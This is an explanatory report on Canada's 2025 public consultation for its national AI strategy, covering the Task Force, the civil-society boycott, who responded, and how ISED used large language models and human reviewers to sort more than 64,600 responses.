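# The results of Canada's national AI strategy consultation and how AI was used to analyze them

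## The consultation and what was released

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal ministry for industry and research policy, held an online public consultation from October 1 to October 31, 2025, on what a new national strategy on artificial intelligence (AI) should contain. More than 11,300 people and organizations took part, the most in the ministry's history, and the 28 members of an AI Strategy Task Force wrote their own reports. ISED sorted this material with the help of large language models, AI systems that can read and write text on instruction. In February 2026, it published the results as *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, usually called by its subtitle, *Summary of Inputs*. The strategy itself, *AI for All*, followed on June 4, 2026.

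### Canadian AI policy before the consultation

Canada already had a national AI strategy and, according to Global News, was the first country to launch one. The Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy began in 2017 as a research program. According to ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the government put 125 million Canadian dollars into a first phase under the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). The program supported university research chairs and three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. A second phase received $443.8 million from the 2021 budget and another $174 million in late 2024. It continued to fund research and also aimed to get businesses to use AI and to develop technical standards for it.

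None of this regulated AI, which Justin Trudeau's government had tried to do with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, tabled in June 2022. *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025) described the goal as a comprehensive regulatory framework. The bill died on January 6, 2025, when the Governor General accepted Trudeau's request to prorogue Parliament, ending the session. Every bill still before Parliament lapses at that point, as the law firm Blakes explained, and a government that wants one back has to reintroduce it at first reading. The act had drawn heavy criticism because the government consulted so little about it. The law professor Teresa Scassa wrote in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the episode should have taught ISED how much people wanted a say in AI policy.

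After the April 2025 election, Prime Minister Mark Carney created the post of minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation and gave it to Evan Solomon, a former journalist who had just been elected to Parliament for the first time. Until then, AI had fallen largely under the industry minister, according to paNOW's *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025). Solomon, whose office is at ISED, was still the minister in September 2026, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026).

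### From the announcement to the strategy

In September 2025 Solomon said that a "refreshed" strategy would be ready by the end of the year. The radio station GX94 reported that a task force of about 20 people would consult their networks and report back in November, while the government collected the public's views separately. Solomon formally announced the task force and the public consultation on September 26, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, five days before the consultation opened. The Task Force eventually had 28 members. Members of the public could fill in a 26-question survey or email a submission in any form.

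Solomon postponed the strategy from year-end to 2026, citing the need to absorb more than 11,000 submissions, the technology news site BetaKit reported in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. The Task Force reports came out in February instead of November. Scassa called the original timelines "simply unrealistic" and noted that the public, unlike the Task Force, got no extension.

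Sources differ by a day on when the results came out. On the federal open-data portal, ISED (2026) dated the file of public responses Monday, February 2, and Baker McKenzie gave the same date for the *Summary of Inputs*. The trade publication The Wire Report wrote in *Canadians concerned about AI's impact on environment, children* that Ottawa had "quietly released" the results on Tuesday, which would be February 3. The files may have gone up on Monday and drawn notice a day later.

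The strategy appeared four months later. The government previewed the strategy's six pillars in an April 2026 budget document, the Spring Economic Update, according to a later Baker McKenzie bulletin. Carney launched *AI for All* on June 4, "after months of delay" (Ha, 2026, *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*). The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) listed the public submissions and the Task Force among the strategy's inputs. ISED describes the Task Force as a time-limited body that has completed its mandate. A new Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence has been advising on how the strategy develops since October 2, 2026.

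### What a consultation is for

In a public consultation, a government publishes questions before it decides, anyone may answer, and officials go through the answers for facts, objections and proposals they did not have. Ministers do not have to follow the answers. *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, the paper that opened ISED's next consultation, says that the strategy's commitment to work on AI transparency "does not predetermine the outcomes". The consultation would inform, among other things, whether any further action was needed.

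Unlike a vote, where each eligible person has one ballot and the options are fixed in advance, a consultation is not decided by a count. One well-informed answer that points out a flaw in a proposal may be more useful to an official than a hundred that simply oppose it.

An opinion poll, by contrast, is meant to estimate what a whole population thinks. The pollster chooses a sample intended to resemble that population and asks everyone in it the same questions. ISED used survey figures of this kind to describe public opinion in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which reported that 34 percent of Canadians thought AI was good for society and 36 percent thought it was harmful. Percentages from the consultation can't be used to estimate public opinion, because its respondents selected themselves. People with a professional stake, a strong opinion or free time are more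 likely to respond. If 60 percent of respondents had opposed a measure, the share of all Canadians who opposed it could have been 30 percent or 80 percent.

### The released documents

ISED released three things. The first was the *Summary of Inputs*, a 19-page report with a French edition, *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d'IA* (2026). It has separate chapters on the public's answers and the Task Force reports, a page on how ISED used AI in the analysis, and annexes listing the survey questions and the Task Force members.

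The document has attracted attention outside Canadian politics because of that page on AI. A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, then trained further to respond usefully to written instructions. A user can give it a survey answer and a list of themes and get back the theme that seems to fit, or give it a thousand answers and get back a paragraph. Older software mostly counted words, so it might have grouped "give AI firms tax credits" with "stop giving AI firms tax credits", which a language model will usually separate. A language model can also mislabel an answer or produce a fluent sentence that the answers do not support, so its output needs checking. ISED used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, together with a commercial survey tool and human reviewers, and included some of the output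 in the summary.

The second release was a spreadsheet of what the public wrote, which ISED posted on the open-data portal. A *respondent* is a person or organization that took part, and ISED counted more than 11,300. A *response* is one respondent's answer to one question, and there were more than 64,600. Respondents therefore gave fewer than six responses on average, leaving about 20 of the 26 questions blank. The number of responses that raise a concern doesn't show how many people share it, because 1,000 responses could come from 1,000 people or from 200 people who each raised it under five questions. Official sources use the terms inconsistently. ISED's transparency paper called the 11,300 "responses", and the Prime Minister of Canada called them "submissions".

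The third was ISED's ZIP file of the 32 Task Force reports. There are more reports than members because some members wrote more than one. The reports total 348 pages, according to a BetaKit article quoted in *Engagements on Canada's Next A.I. Strategy*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy.

ISED also received close to 300 supplementary policy papers, letters and other submissions that did not directly answer the survey questions. They came from private individuals, academics, businesses, government organizations and non-government organizations. The *Summary of Inputs* has about a page and a half on them and covers only the last three groups. When ISED told readers where to find the underlying material, it mentioned only the public dataset and the Task Force reports. The supplementary papers are therefore the hardest part of the record for outsiders to check.

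### The findings

ISED grouped its questions under eight subject headings, which it called pillars, and reported the findings under the same eight. The table summarizes ISED's account of the public's answers. Here, "sovereign" means under Canadian control, and "compute" is the processing power that AI systems run on.

| Pillar | What respondents wanted | What worried them |
|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | Competitive pay, scholarships and immigration reform; domestic compute and shared data | Short-term hype; threats to ethical standards and academic independence |
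| Adoption by industry and governments | A move from pilot projects to real use; AI that assists workers; standards for each sector | Premature deployment, job losses, privacy, environmental harm |
| Commercialization | Canadian ownership of data and intellectual property; grants, tax credits and government purchasing | Foreign dominance, an AI bubble, exploitation of creative work |
| Scaling companies and attracting investment | Easier access to capital; a sovereign wealth fund with a venture capital arm | An AI bubble; the pursuit of global dominance ahead of social safety nets |
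| Safe AI and public trust | Certification according to risk, independent audits, disclosure of AI use, penalties | Bias, privacy breaches, job losses, environmental footprint |
| Education and skills | Basic AI literacy for everyone and advanced training for specialists | Job losses, environmental harm, mental dependence on AI |
| Infrastructure | Sovereign compute; a national roadmap; partnerships with private firms | Reliance on foreign providers, rural gaps, energy and water use |
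| Security | AI security centres, staged attacks to test systems, strict liability laws, human oversight | Misuse, misinformation, weak points in critical infrastructure |

ISED attached no numbers to these findings, so the table shows which ideas came up but not how many people held them. None of the 26 questions asked about the environment, but respondents raised it themselves, and environmental concerns appear in ISED's account of every pillar except security.

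Some findings applied across the pillars. Respondents wanted consent and payment for creators whose work goes into AI systems, a concern ISED attributed to "Canadians and Indigenous communities". They also said that marginalized groups are under-represented in AI, which results in biased systems. ISED reported that stakeholders "were divided between optimism for AI's potential and skepticism about its risks." Supporters expected productivity and growth, while critics expected ethical, environmental and social harm.

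ISED summarized the Task Force reports under the same eight headings, but the tone is different. According to ISED, advisers wanted faster immigration for researchers, reformed tax incentives, simpler procurement and a government willing to be an early customer for Canadian AI. The summary also includes safeguards and independent audits, but not the job losses or the AI bubble that recur in the public's answers. It mentions energy mainly as a Canadian advantage, because the country's electricity is cheap and clean.

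ISED and its critics disagree about whether the summary is a fair account of all this. ISED maintained that human reviewers had validated the AI-generated analysis and that the method allowed "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time". BetaKit objected that ISED gave no counts, no prompts and no definition of a successful classification. According to Scassa, the law professor Michael Geist argued that ISED had softened the results to suggest a consensus that was not there. Scassa credited the ministry with publishing the raw material that made such criticism possible. When a reporter working on BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* asked how the ministry had weighted the answers, the minister's office pointed to the summary and the data file but did not comment on the weighting.

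## Who was asked, what they were asked and who answered

ISED gave the public 30 days to answer 26 open questions, and had a group of experts work on the same subjects separately. While the consultation was still running, critics objected to the deadline, the questions and the choice of experts, and some refused to take part.

### The 30-day window

The government called the exercise a "national sprint". The new strategy was to arrive nearly two years earlier than planned, according to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CKOM. Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, told the news agency that a 30-day timeline for such a strategy was "almost unheard of", but that he liked the urgency because AI was moving fast and Canada has always struggled to adopt new technology as quickly as some other countries. The report cited a C.D. Howe Institute paper that ranked Canada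 second in the world for top-tier AI researchers but 20th among OECD countries for AI adoption in 2023.

Teresa Scassa objected that the short deadline favoured "those with time and resources". Civil society groups, small businesses and people with full workloads at home or at work find such deadlines hardest to meet, Scassa wrote. A bank, unlike most women's shelters, has staff who answer government consultations as part of their job. Finding the form also took some effort. In *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy*, her post at the launch, Scassa wrote that the press release sent people to "Consulting Canadians", the name of a Statistics Canada site, without a link. She assumed the government meant "Consulting with Canadians", a page on its open-government portal.

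Turnout was a record, so a month was enough for a great many people, but the turnout figure doesn't show who ran out of time. The short window also did little to speed up the strategy, which came out seven months after the consultation closed. Giving the public a second month would have added only modestly to that wait. ISED allowed more time for its next AI consultation, on transparency. The Government of Canada (2026) announced it in July, and the law firm Miller Thomson (2026) gave the closing date as September 23, at least seven weeks later.

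ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a set of briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, mentions separate talks with provinces and territories, National Indigenous Organizations, and privacy, human rights, disability and inclusion groups. ISED expected their input in the first half of November. The *Summary of Inputs* has no section on these talks, so readers cannot tell what came of them.

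### The questions

ISED asked 26 questions: four about research and talent, four about scaling companies and attracting investment, and three under each of the other six pillars. The questions on scaling and investment, together with the three on commercialization, made seven about building and financing AI companies. Three dealt with safety and public trust. Several of the 26 combined two questions, so the list has 33 question marks. A person who answered only half of a double question still counted as giving one response.

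Some questions presupposed a position. One question about companies was "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" Own the Podium is a program that funds Canadian athletes with a chance of winning Olympic medals. The question presupposes that Canada should have national champions in AI, that support can produce them and that success means beating other countries. Someone who opposes public money for AI companies has to reject those premises before answering.

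Another question was how government and industry could "work together to accelerate responsible uptake". The word "responsible" allows for disagreement about how organizations should adopt AI, but the wording presupposes that they should adopt it faster. A third was how Canada could build public trust in AI while addressing its risks. This wording acknowledges the risks but still presents distrust as something to overcome, while a respondent might think it is deserved.

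Not every question leaned towards industry. ISED asked which "frameworks, standards, regulations and norms are needed", which assumes that some are, and a company founder who wants no new rules could call that leading too. It also asked how to make people more aware of AI's limitations and biases. A government that has already decided to promote AI may reasonably ask how to do so, but ISED did not ask whether there were areas where Canada should not use AI, and it had no question on job losses, privacy or the use of creative work to train AI systems. It mentioned intellectual property once, as something for Canadian companies to keep.

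The questions were open-ended, and many people used their answers to raise objections, which a multiple-choice survey with the same assumptions would not have allowed. The framing still affects word counts of the answers, since respondents tend to repeat the terms of the question.

The published list may also omit part of what respondents saw. The Canadian Bar Association's submission, *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, reproduces the first question with a bracketed note suggesting points to cover, including "first-mover advantage" and where to "compete, collaborate or defer". ISED's annex does not include this note. If the form had similar notes under the other questions, respondents had more prompting than the annex shows.

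### The Task Force

The government announced the Task Force with 27 members and later added one. ISED's membership page, *AI Strategy Task Force*, assigns each person to one of the eight pillars and says that they would "consult their networks". Eleven of the 28 have posts at named companies, including the AI developer Cohere, the consulting firm CGI, the Royal Bank of Canada and the venture capital firm Inovia Capital. Six are professors or deans: three in computer science and one each in engineering, management and medicine. The others include a researcher from the Canadian Union of Public Employees, the head of the First Nations Technology Council and an executive of LawZero, an AI safety organization that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched.

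Scassa told the Canadian Press that this membership was "skewed towards industry voices and the adoption of AI technologies." In her post at the launch, she wrote that few members specialized in the ethical or social side of AI and none were experts in its environmental effects or labour issues. The union researcher is a partial exception on labour, although ISED placed her under education and skills. Only three of the original members worked on safe AI and public trust, and one was the chief AI officer of Cohere, whose model ISED later used to analyze the results. A cultural-sector coalition told MPs in early October that it was disappointed to have no seat.

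The instruction to consult networks also worried Scassa, who called it "insider networking" that could create echo chambers. Because these conversations were between private citizens, she doubted they would leave records that anyone could request under the Access to Information Act. The public has no way of finding out whom members spoke to unless the members choose to name them.

Luc Vinet, a physicist who runs the AI research consortium IVADO, told the Canadian Press that his reaction to the approach was "quite positive overall". It also has a practical advantage, because someone who has built a data centre or run a venture fund can write a detailed proposal about it, which few members of the public could do in a survey box, though that person's employer may also stand to gain from the proposal. Blit did not want to criticize the Task Force but noticed its tilt towards industry, and asked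 who would argue for education, literacy and benefits for every Canadian. In response to the criticism, Solomon's spokesperson said the group was diverse and came "from across Canada as well as across sectors." That addresses geography and the range of industries, but not Scassa's complaint about missing expertise.

The sharpest dispute over membership was about race. Gideon Christian, who holds a research chair in AI and law at the University of Calgary, wrote in Policy Options (2025) that none of the original 27 members was Black. He considered this a serious gap because of evidence that AI systems harm Black people in particular, for example through false arrests after facial recognition misidentifies them. When he asked, Solomon's office said it had "not received confirmation" that any member identified as Black. He then posted a composite of the members' portraits on LinkedIn, which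 drew more than 100,000 impressions. On October 15, he and 59 other Black academics, professionals and allies sent Carney and Solomon an open letter asking for representation by people with relevant expertise.

*A clear act of tokenism*, in the Canadian Bar Association's *National Magazine*, reports that the government added a 28th member, a Black law student, on the day the letter went out. The title quotes Christian, who said he objected to a "reactive gesture" that passed over established Black experts in the field, not to the student. The appointment may already have been in preparation, but the government had heard the criticism before that day because Christian had raised it with the minister's office and in public. He decided not to make a submission.

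### The open letter and the boycott

A broader group of critics refused to take part. Their letter, the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, went to Solomon, Industry Minister Mélanie Joly and the Task Force in October. The association is one of 41 organizations on the list of signatories, along with both Canadian sections of Amnesty International, the women's organization YWCA Canada and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. On November 1, the Centre for Free Expression's *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (2025) reported 41 organizations and more than 120 individuals, or over 160 signatories in all. By March 2026 the total had reached 275.

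The signatories demanded a new deadline of February 2, 2026, a more representative Task Force, and a rewritten survey without what they called leading language and predetermined framing. Much of the letter lists harms they thought the process ignored, including job discrimination, data centres' use of water and energy, sexual deepfakes, surveillance, and suicides by teenagers after long exchanges with chatbots. They called the exercise a "pseudo-consultation" meant to lend legitimacy to decisions the government had already made. As evidence, they cited Solomon's statement that he wanted to move away from "over-indexing" on harm prevention.

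ISED kept the deadline, the questions and, apart from the 28th member, the Task Force. The *Summary of Inputs* does not mention the dispute. Scassa criticized this omission because she regarded the pushback as part of the consultation's outcome. Solomon defended the process in general terms on December 3, according to the Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence* (2025). He described the Task Force as leaders from "research, industry, labour and civil society" and called the process fully transparent because the government would publish the reports and the public's submissions.

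The new deadline would have delayed the results. It fell on February 2, the date ISED gave the data file it released with the results, so officials would have started their analysis at about the time they actually published it. A one-month extension would have been easier to fit in, but the signatories did not propose one.

Other critics were less opposed to the process. *Canada's AI—Our Voices, Our Future*, a separate letter from civil society groups to several ministers, asked for a strategy based on inclusion and shared values. Future of Good's *Canada's AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council* reports that a social sector coalition proposed adding a Civil Society and Communities Council alongside the Task Force. In November, the public employees' union, cited here by its French initials as SCFP (2025), told Solomon that it welcomed its employee's place on the Task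 Force but was very worried about the short deadline and the integrity of the process, though one of its locals had signed the boycott letter.

The boycott was also less complete than the letter suggests. OpenMedia (2025), a digital rights group that signed it, refused to answer what it called biased questions but sent ISED a long submission on November 5, based on an August survey of its supporters that drew 3,020 responses. Of four priorities that Solomon had set for his ministry, 81 percent of respondents supported Canadian sovereignty over AI, 34 percent promoting public trust, 23 percent growing the AI sector and 10 percent encouraging adoption. The survey can't show what Canadians in general want, although OpenMedia presented it that way, because its respondents chose to take part and came from a community that already cared about digital rights. ISED's results have the same limitation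 because its respondents also chose to take part.

The 160 missing signatories would hardly have changed any count among 11,300 respondents. Their absence probably had more effect on the content of the responses, because many of them study AI's effects on policing, immigration or work and could have described specific cases and remedies.

### The People's Consultation on AI

The signatories promised their own consultation and opened it on January 21, 2026. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026) describes the plan. Anyone could submit anything from neighbourhood discussion notes to an expert analysis. The organizers provided background reading, optional questions for different levels of knowledge and a guide to holding local discussions, which they called micro-consultations. They also promised to publish the submissions.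 They distrusted ISED's consultation partly because, they said, AI "rather than public officials" was assessing the responses. ISED says it used both, with human reviewers checking the models' work.

The People's Consultation drew 65 submissions, which the organizers sent to Carney, Joly and Solomon on March 30, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Several were about job loss. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted mandatory equity and human rights assessments for public-sector AI, and openness about the use of AI in immigration, policing and national security. One suggestion, from a micro-consultation run by the AI Ethical Futures Lab, was to tax corporations that benefit from AI. Other submissions cited the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had deactivated the shooter's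 account over violent activities but had not told the police. A parents' group in Vancouver objected that public discussion treats AI as inevitable.

Twelve of the 65 came from micro-consultations. Marita, who took part in one of them, browsed the others and reports in *Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI* (2026) that many raised the same issues: governance, regulation, the environment, privacy and copyright. Most of these also appear in ISED's summary of the public's answers, so the boycotters' main concerns reached the government through other people. The People's Consultation added more detail and some specific remedies. The totals of 65 and 11,300 are a poor measure of support for either exercise, since one submission could report on a whole meeting and one ISED respondent could have answered a single question.

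### Who answered

Eighty-three percent of ISED's respondents said they were answering as individuals and about 17 percent for an organization. Just over half described themselves as interested Canadians, 19 percent as business representatives, 13 percent as academics or researchers and 4 percent as representatives of governments or regulators. ISED did not say how many people answered these two questions. It did say how many answered the questions on sector, age and location, and most respondents left all three blank.

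| Detail | Respondents who gave it | Share of all respondents | Largest group among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | 1,860 | 16% | IT, technology and cybersecurity, 35% |
| Age | 3,146 | 28% | 35 to 44, 30% |
| Location | 3,132 | 28% | Ontario, 39% |

The 35 percent figure for technology represents 645 of the 1,860 people who answered the question, or about 6 percent of all respondents. The true share could be higher, because many technology workers may have skipped the question, but there is no way to tell from these figures. ISED's results page lists the 35 percent without mentioning the 1,860, so a reader would naturally take it as a share of all 11,000 participants. The page also gives 12 percent for academia and 10 percent for health care, while the *Summary of Inputs* gives 13 and 12.

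The sector counts add up to 2,773, but only 1,860 people answered the question, so respondents could evidently pick more than one sector. The categories also overlap, since "SME" (small and medium-sized enterprises) is a size of business, not a sector. ISED asked "What sector does your organization fall under?" and may have put the question only to the 17 percent who wrote on behalf of an organization, since their number is close to 1,860. If so, the 35 percent describes the organizations that took part and doesn't show where the individual respondents worked.

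Respondents tended to be in the middle of their working lives. Only 156 people, or 5 percent of those who answered, were 65 or older, compared with nearly one in five Canadians. Four were under 18, although the consultation covered education and children's use of AI.

The most striking gap is in Quebec, which has about 22 percent of Canada's population but supplied 7.6 percent of the respondents who gave a location, or roughly 240 people. British Columbia, with a much smaller population, supplied 20.6 percent. Ontario's 39 percent matches its share of the population. The percentages ISED listed add up to only about 87, and it did not explain the remainder. Even if all the unaccounted-for respondents lived in Quebec, the province would still fall slightly short of its share. ISED gave no reason for Quebec's low figure. Several Quebec organizations, including the human rights group Ligue des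 droits et libertés, had joined the boycott, but that alone could not account for the gap.

ISED did not require respondents to give their names, which became an issue in Parliament. At the December hearing, Bloc Québécois MP Maxime Blanchette-Joncas cited a report in the newspaper La Presse that people could respond anonymously, and asked Solomon to guarantee that foreign actors had not influenced the results. Solomon gave no guarantee, repeated that the submissions would be public and said he did not know every name. Blanchette-Joncas then moved that the committee order the government to hand over a full list of participants, according to the Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Minutes of Proceedings*.

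About 2 percent of those who gave a location, or about 60 people, said they were outside Canada. This doesn't rule out foreign interference, since anyone trying to interfere would be unlikely to admit it. Anonymous responses also make it harder to detect one person filling in the form several times. But requiring names would have discouraged public servants, as well as employees who wanted to criticize their own company's use of AI. ISED used an anonymous survey again for its 2026 transparency consultation.

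Respondents gave fewer than six answers each on average, but a minority may also have supplied most of the answers. If 2,000 people answered all 26 questions, about a sixth of the respondents would have supplied 52,000 of the 64,600 responses, or four-fifths. The other 9,300 people would have averaged fewer than one and a half each.

### Respondents and the wider public

This would matter less if ISED had chosen its respondents at random. In a random sample, each person has a known chance of selection, so the sample differs from the population only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large the difference is likely to be. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95 out of 100 such samples will give a result within that distance of the true figure. With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is about 3 percentage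 points. With 11,300 people, it would be about 0.9 points.

That second figure has no meaning for ISED's consultation, because people chose whether to take part. Suppose 30 percent of Canadians opposed a measure and opponents were three and a half times as likely as everyone else to fill in the form. Then 60 percent of respondents would oppose it. If ten times as many people replied in the same pattern, the result would still be 60 percent, because a bigger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for differences in motivation. Fewer than three in every 10,000 Canadians responded, so even a small number of highly motivated people could shift the results.

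Weighting can correct part of the problem by counting each Quebec response more heavily until the province reaches its proper share. But about 72 percent of respondents gave no location, and the Quebecers who responded may differ from those who didn't. Many commercial pollsters have a milder version of this problem because they recruit from panels of volunteers, but they choose whom to invite and know the age and region of everyone who answers.

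Opinion surveys are therefore better evidence of what Canadians as a whole think. BetaKit reported that in 2025 the polling firm Abacus Data found that 61 percent of Canadians saw AI as a threat to jobs, privacy and social stability. In the same research, 52 percent doubted that Ottawa could be trusted to supervise AI in the public's interest. OpenMedia cited a Leger poll in which 85 percent wanted governments to regulate AI tools, and a KPMG report in which 79 percent were concerned about negative outcomes.

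These numbers suggest much more worry than the survey result in *AI for All*, in which about as many Canadians called AI good for society as called it harmful. The difference may be due mostly to the questions, since a person can see AI as a threat to jobs, want it regulated and still think it does more good than harm. Canadians will appear evenly split if a government quotes only the question about good and harm, but close to agreement if it quotes the one about regulation. In his foreword to the French edition of the strategy from ISED, Solomon wrote that Canadians want AI that is safe, reliable and sovereign. The polls are consistent with his claim about safety, but the consultation cannot show how many Canadians want AI of this kind.

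ISED could have combined a survey with deliberative sessions, as an earlier federal project did. A report from ISED (2022) covers that project's survey of people living in Canada about AI and the deliberative sessions, in which participants discussed examples of AI use. A survey of that kind can estimate how common a view is, and the discussions can show why people hold it. Both take time to organize, and neither is open to everyone who wants to speak.

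An open consultation is good at turning up arguments that officials did not think to ask about. A poll limited to the subjects of ISED's 26 questions would have missed the environment altogether. An open consultation also shows who cares enough to write. Among respondents who named a sector, arts, entertainment and recreation was the third-largest, with 272 people, ahead of academia and well ahead of finance. The Task Force had no one from the cultural sector, so artists' requests for consent and payment when AI companies use their work reached ISED mainly through the public's answers.

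## Sorting the answers with language models

ISED had more than 64,600 responses to read and sort. At a minute each, one person would need about 1,080 hours, or 29 weeks of full-time work, just to read them. ISED used software for most of this work. The *Summary of Inputs* describes the method in a paragraph near the start and on a page after the conclusion, naming the tools and the main steps but leaving out most of the detail.

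### The steps

ISED used two systems to analyze the answers. SimpleSurvey, a commercial Canadian survey tool, picks out keywords and topics in open-ended answers and estimates whether the writer sounds positive or negative. ISED also built its own "classification pipeline", a series of automated steps based on large language models. BetaKit described SimpleSurvey as coming first, but ISED did not give an order, so the two may have run at the same time.

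The table sets out what ISED disclosed about the process and what it left open.

| Step | What ISED disclosed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Language models cleaned the responses | Whether they only removed blanks and stray characters or also rewrote text |
| Building a taxonomy | The pipeline used a structured set of themes and subthemes | The list itself, its length and who drafted it |
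| Labeling | The pipeline put responses into "specific intents"; ISED also classified them by question, pillar and sentiment | Whether a response could have more than one intent |
| Human review | People checked "at several stages" that the intents made sense | How many people, which stages and how many responses they read |
| Outside advice | Canadian research experts commented on the method | Who they were and what ISED changed as a result |

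The order of the steps is partly inferred. ISED mentions cleaning before categorizing, and software needs a list of themes before it can assign responses to them. Labeling by question and pillar probably needed no AI, because the form recorded which question each person was answering and every question belonged to a pillar. It is less clear when sentiment was analyzed, since ISED mentions it in connection with both SimpleSurvey and the later classification.

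Cleaning can change the results. If an advocacy group gets 500 people to paste in the same paragraph, an analyst has to decide whether to keep 500 copies or treat them as one campaign. Scassa listed detecting such campaigns as a valid use of AI, along with picking out themes and judging sentiment, according to Karadeglija (2025), in *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy*. ISED did not mention campaigns or duplicates when it described its method.

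It did not mention translation either, but Solomon told reporters in December 2025 that an internal AI platform was being used "to translate and summarize" the comments, Karadeglija reported. If the models translated French answers before labeling them, a mistranslation could have put an answer under the wrong theme, and a reviewer who saw only the English version would have had trouble noticing the error.

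### The four models

The pipeline used Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. ISED did not give version numbers for Claude Haiku or Gemini Flash in either the English or the French edition. Several models have been released under each of those names, so anyone repeating the analysis would have to guess which ones ISED used.

Both editions also refer to "Canadian models" in the plural, but Cohere is the only Canadian developer ISED named. ISED may have used more than one Cohere model, used another Canadian model without naming it, or used the plural imprecisely.

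GPT-5 nano was the smallest model in its family, and Haiku and Flash are Anthropic's and Google's lighter, cheaper lines. Command A, Cohere's main general-purpose model at the time, was larger. Small models are commonly used for this kind of work because matching a paragraph to a list of themes seldom takes much reasoning, and an analyst may have to process all 64,600 responses again each time the list or the instructions change. However, a small model is more likely to misread irony or a long answer that changes direction halfway through.

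Consult, a tool the UK government's Incubator for AI built for the same purpose, gives an idea of the cost. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is about half a penny per response. At the same rate, one pass through ISED's responses would have cost about £310, and having four models each process everything would have cost under £1,300. Prices for work of the same quality are also falling roughly tenfold a year, according to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) in *Position*. ISED could therefore have afforded larger models, and its human reviewers' time probably cost more than the models did.

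### One answer with three demands

Someone might answer ISED's question about where AI has the greatest potential in Canada by writing, "Hospitals. Reading scans faster would be great. But make the companies strictly liable when it gets one wrong, and stop data centres using so much water." This answer is invented, but each of its three points appears in some form in ISED's findings.

Keyword software would pick out "hospitals", "scans", "liable" and "water". It might rate the sentiment as neutral because "great" is positive and "wrong" is negative, even though the writer has a clear opinion on each point. Cleaning should not change this answer, but a model instructed to remove irrelevant material might cut the part about water, since the question was not about data centres.

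The pipeline then has to assign an intent to the answer. If it can assign only one, the obvious choice is something like "use AI in health care". That label is correct, so a reviewer would have no reason to object, but it leaves out the demands about liability and water. If 1,000 people wrote answers like this one, the totals would show 1,000 responses in favour of AI in hospitals and none about liability or water. Allowing three intents per answer would keep all three points.

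A single sentiment label has the same weakness. The writer likes medical AI, distrusts the companies selling it and objects to how data centres operate, so "mixed" is accurate but doesn't show what they support or oppose. Each theme would need its own sentiment label. The pillar label is also awkward because the question belongs to the adoption pillar, while ISED reported calls for strict liability under security and concerns about water under infrastructure.

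ISED did not say whether it allowed several intents per response. In software for chatbots and call centres, "intent" means what a customer wants, such as a new password, and the software often assigns only one to each message. It is plausible that ISED did the same, though it may have borrowed only the word. Its findings don't settle the matter. They mention environmental harm under adoption, though no question on adoption asked about it, so the sorting kept at least some off-topic material. But that material could have come from people who wrote about nothing else, whose responses would have needed only one label.

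Consult can assign any number of themes to an answer, including none. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the tool's public record, *Consult*, in May 2025. The record lists this flexibility as one reason for using a language model. The developers had first tried BERTopic, an older program that groups similar texts, but found it difficult to assign one response to several topics. Users also found BERTopic's topics hard to understand and could not easily supply their own list.

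The style of an answer may matter as well as its content. Scassa told Karadeglija that a consultation like this one gets both formal submissions from industry professionals and passionate ones from people worried about their jobs. If a system handles the two differently, the results will be skewed. The invented answer is blunt but clear, while someone who wrote three angry paragraphs about a relative's misread scan might want the same liability law without using the word "liable".

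### Where the themes come from

An analyst can fix the list of themes in advance or draw it from the responses. A fixed list is quick to use and makes consultations easy to compare, but it can miss topics its authors did not expect, as ISED's questions missed the environment. Drawing themes from the responses avoids this, but the result depends on which responses the analyst reads and how readily similar ideas are merged.

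ISED seems to have used both preset categories and themes drawn from the responses. It set the eight pillars in advance and wrote that the models read the submissions to "identify common themes". It did not say whether a model or a person first drafted the list of themes.

When people do this work by hand, they usually read a sample, list the themes they find and apply that list to the rest. The UK's Department for Transport recommends a sample of 100 to 200 responses (*AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation*, 2025). This works well for common views but can miss rare ones. A theme that appears in 1 percent of responses has about a 13 percent chance of not appearing in a random sample of 200 (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). The chance rises to about 82 percent for a theme that appears in one response out of 1,000, which would be about 65 of ISED's responses.

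A language model can process every response, which avoids the sampling problem, but it can still lose rare themes when it condenses the list of topics. Consult, for example, first sorts answers by whether they agree or disagree with the proposal and extracts topics from one batch at a time. It then merges similar topics from different batches into a much shorter list and rewords them so that they no longer take a side. An idea that appears only once could easily be absorbed into a broader topic at this step. Finally, Consult matches each response to the list and gives a reason for each match.

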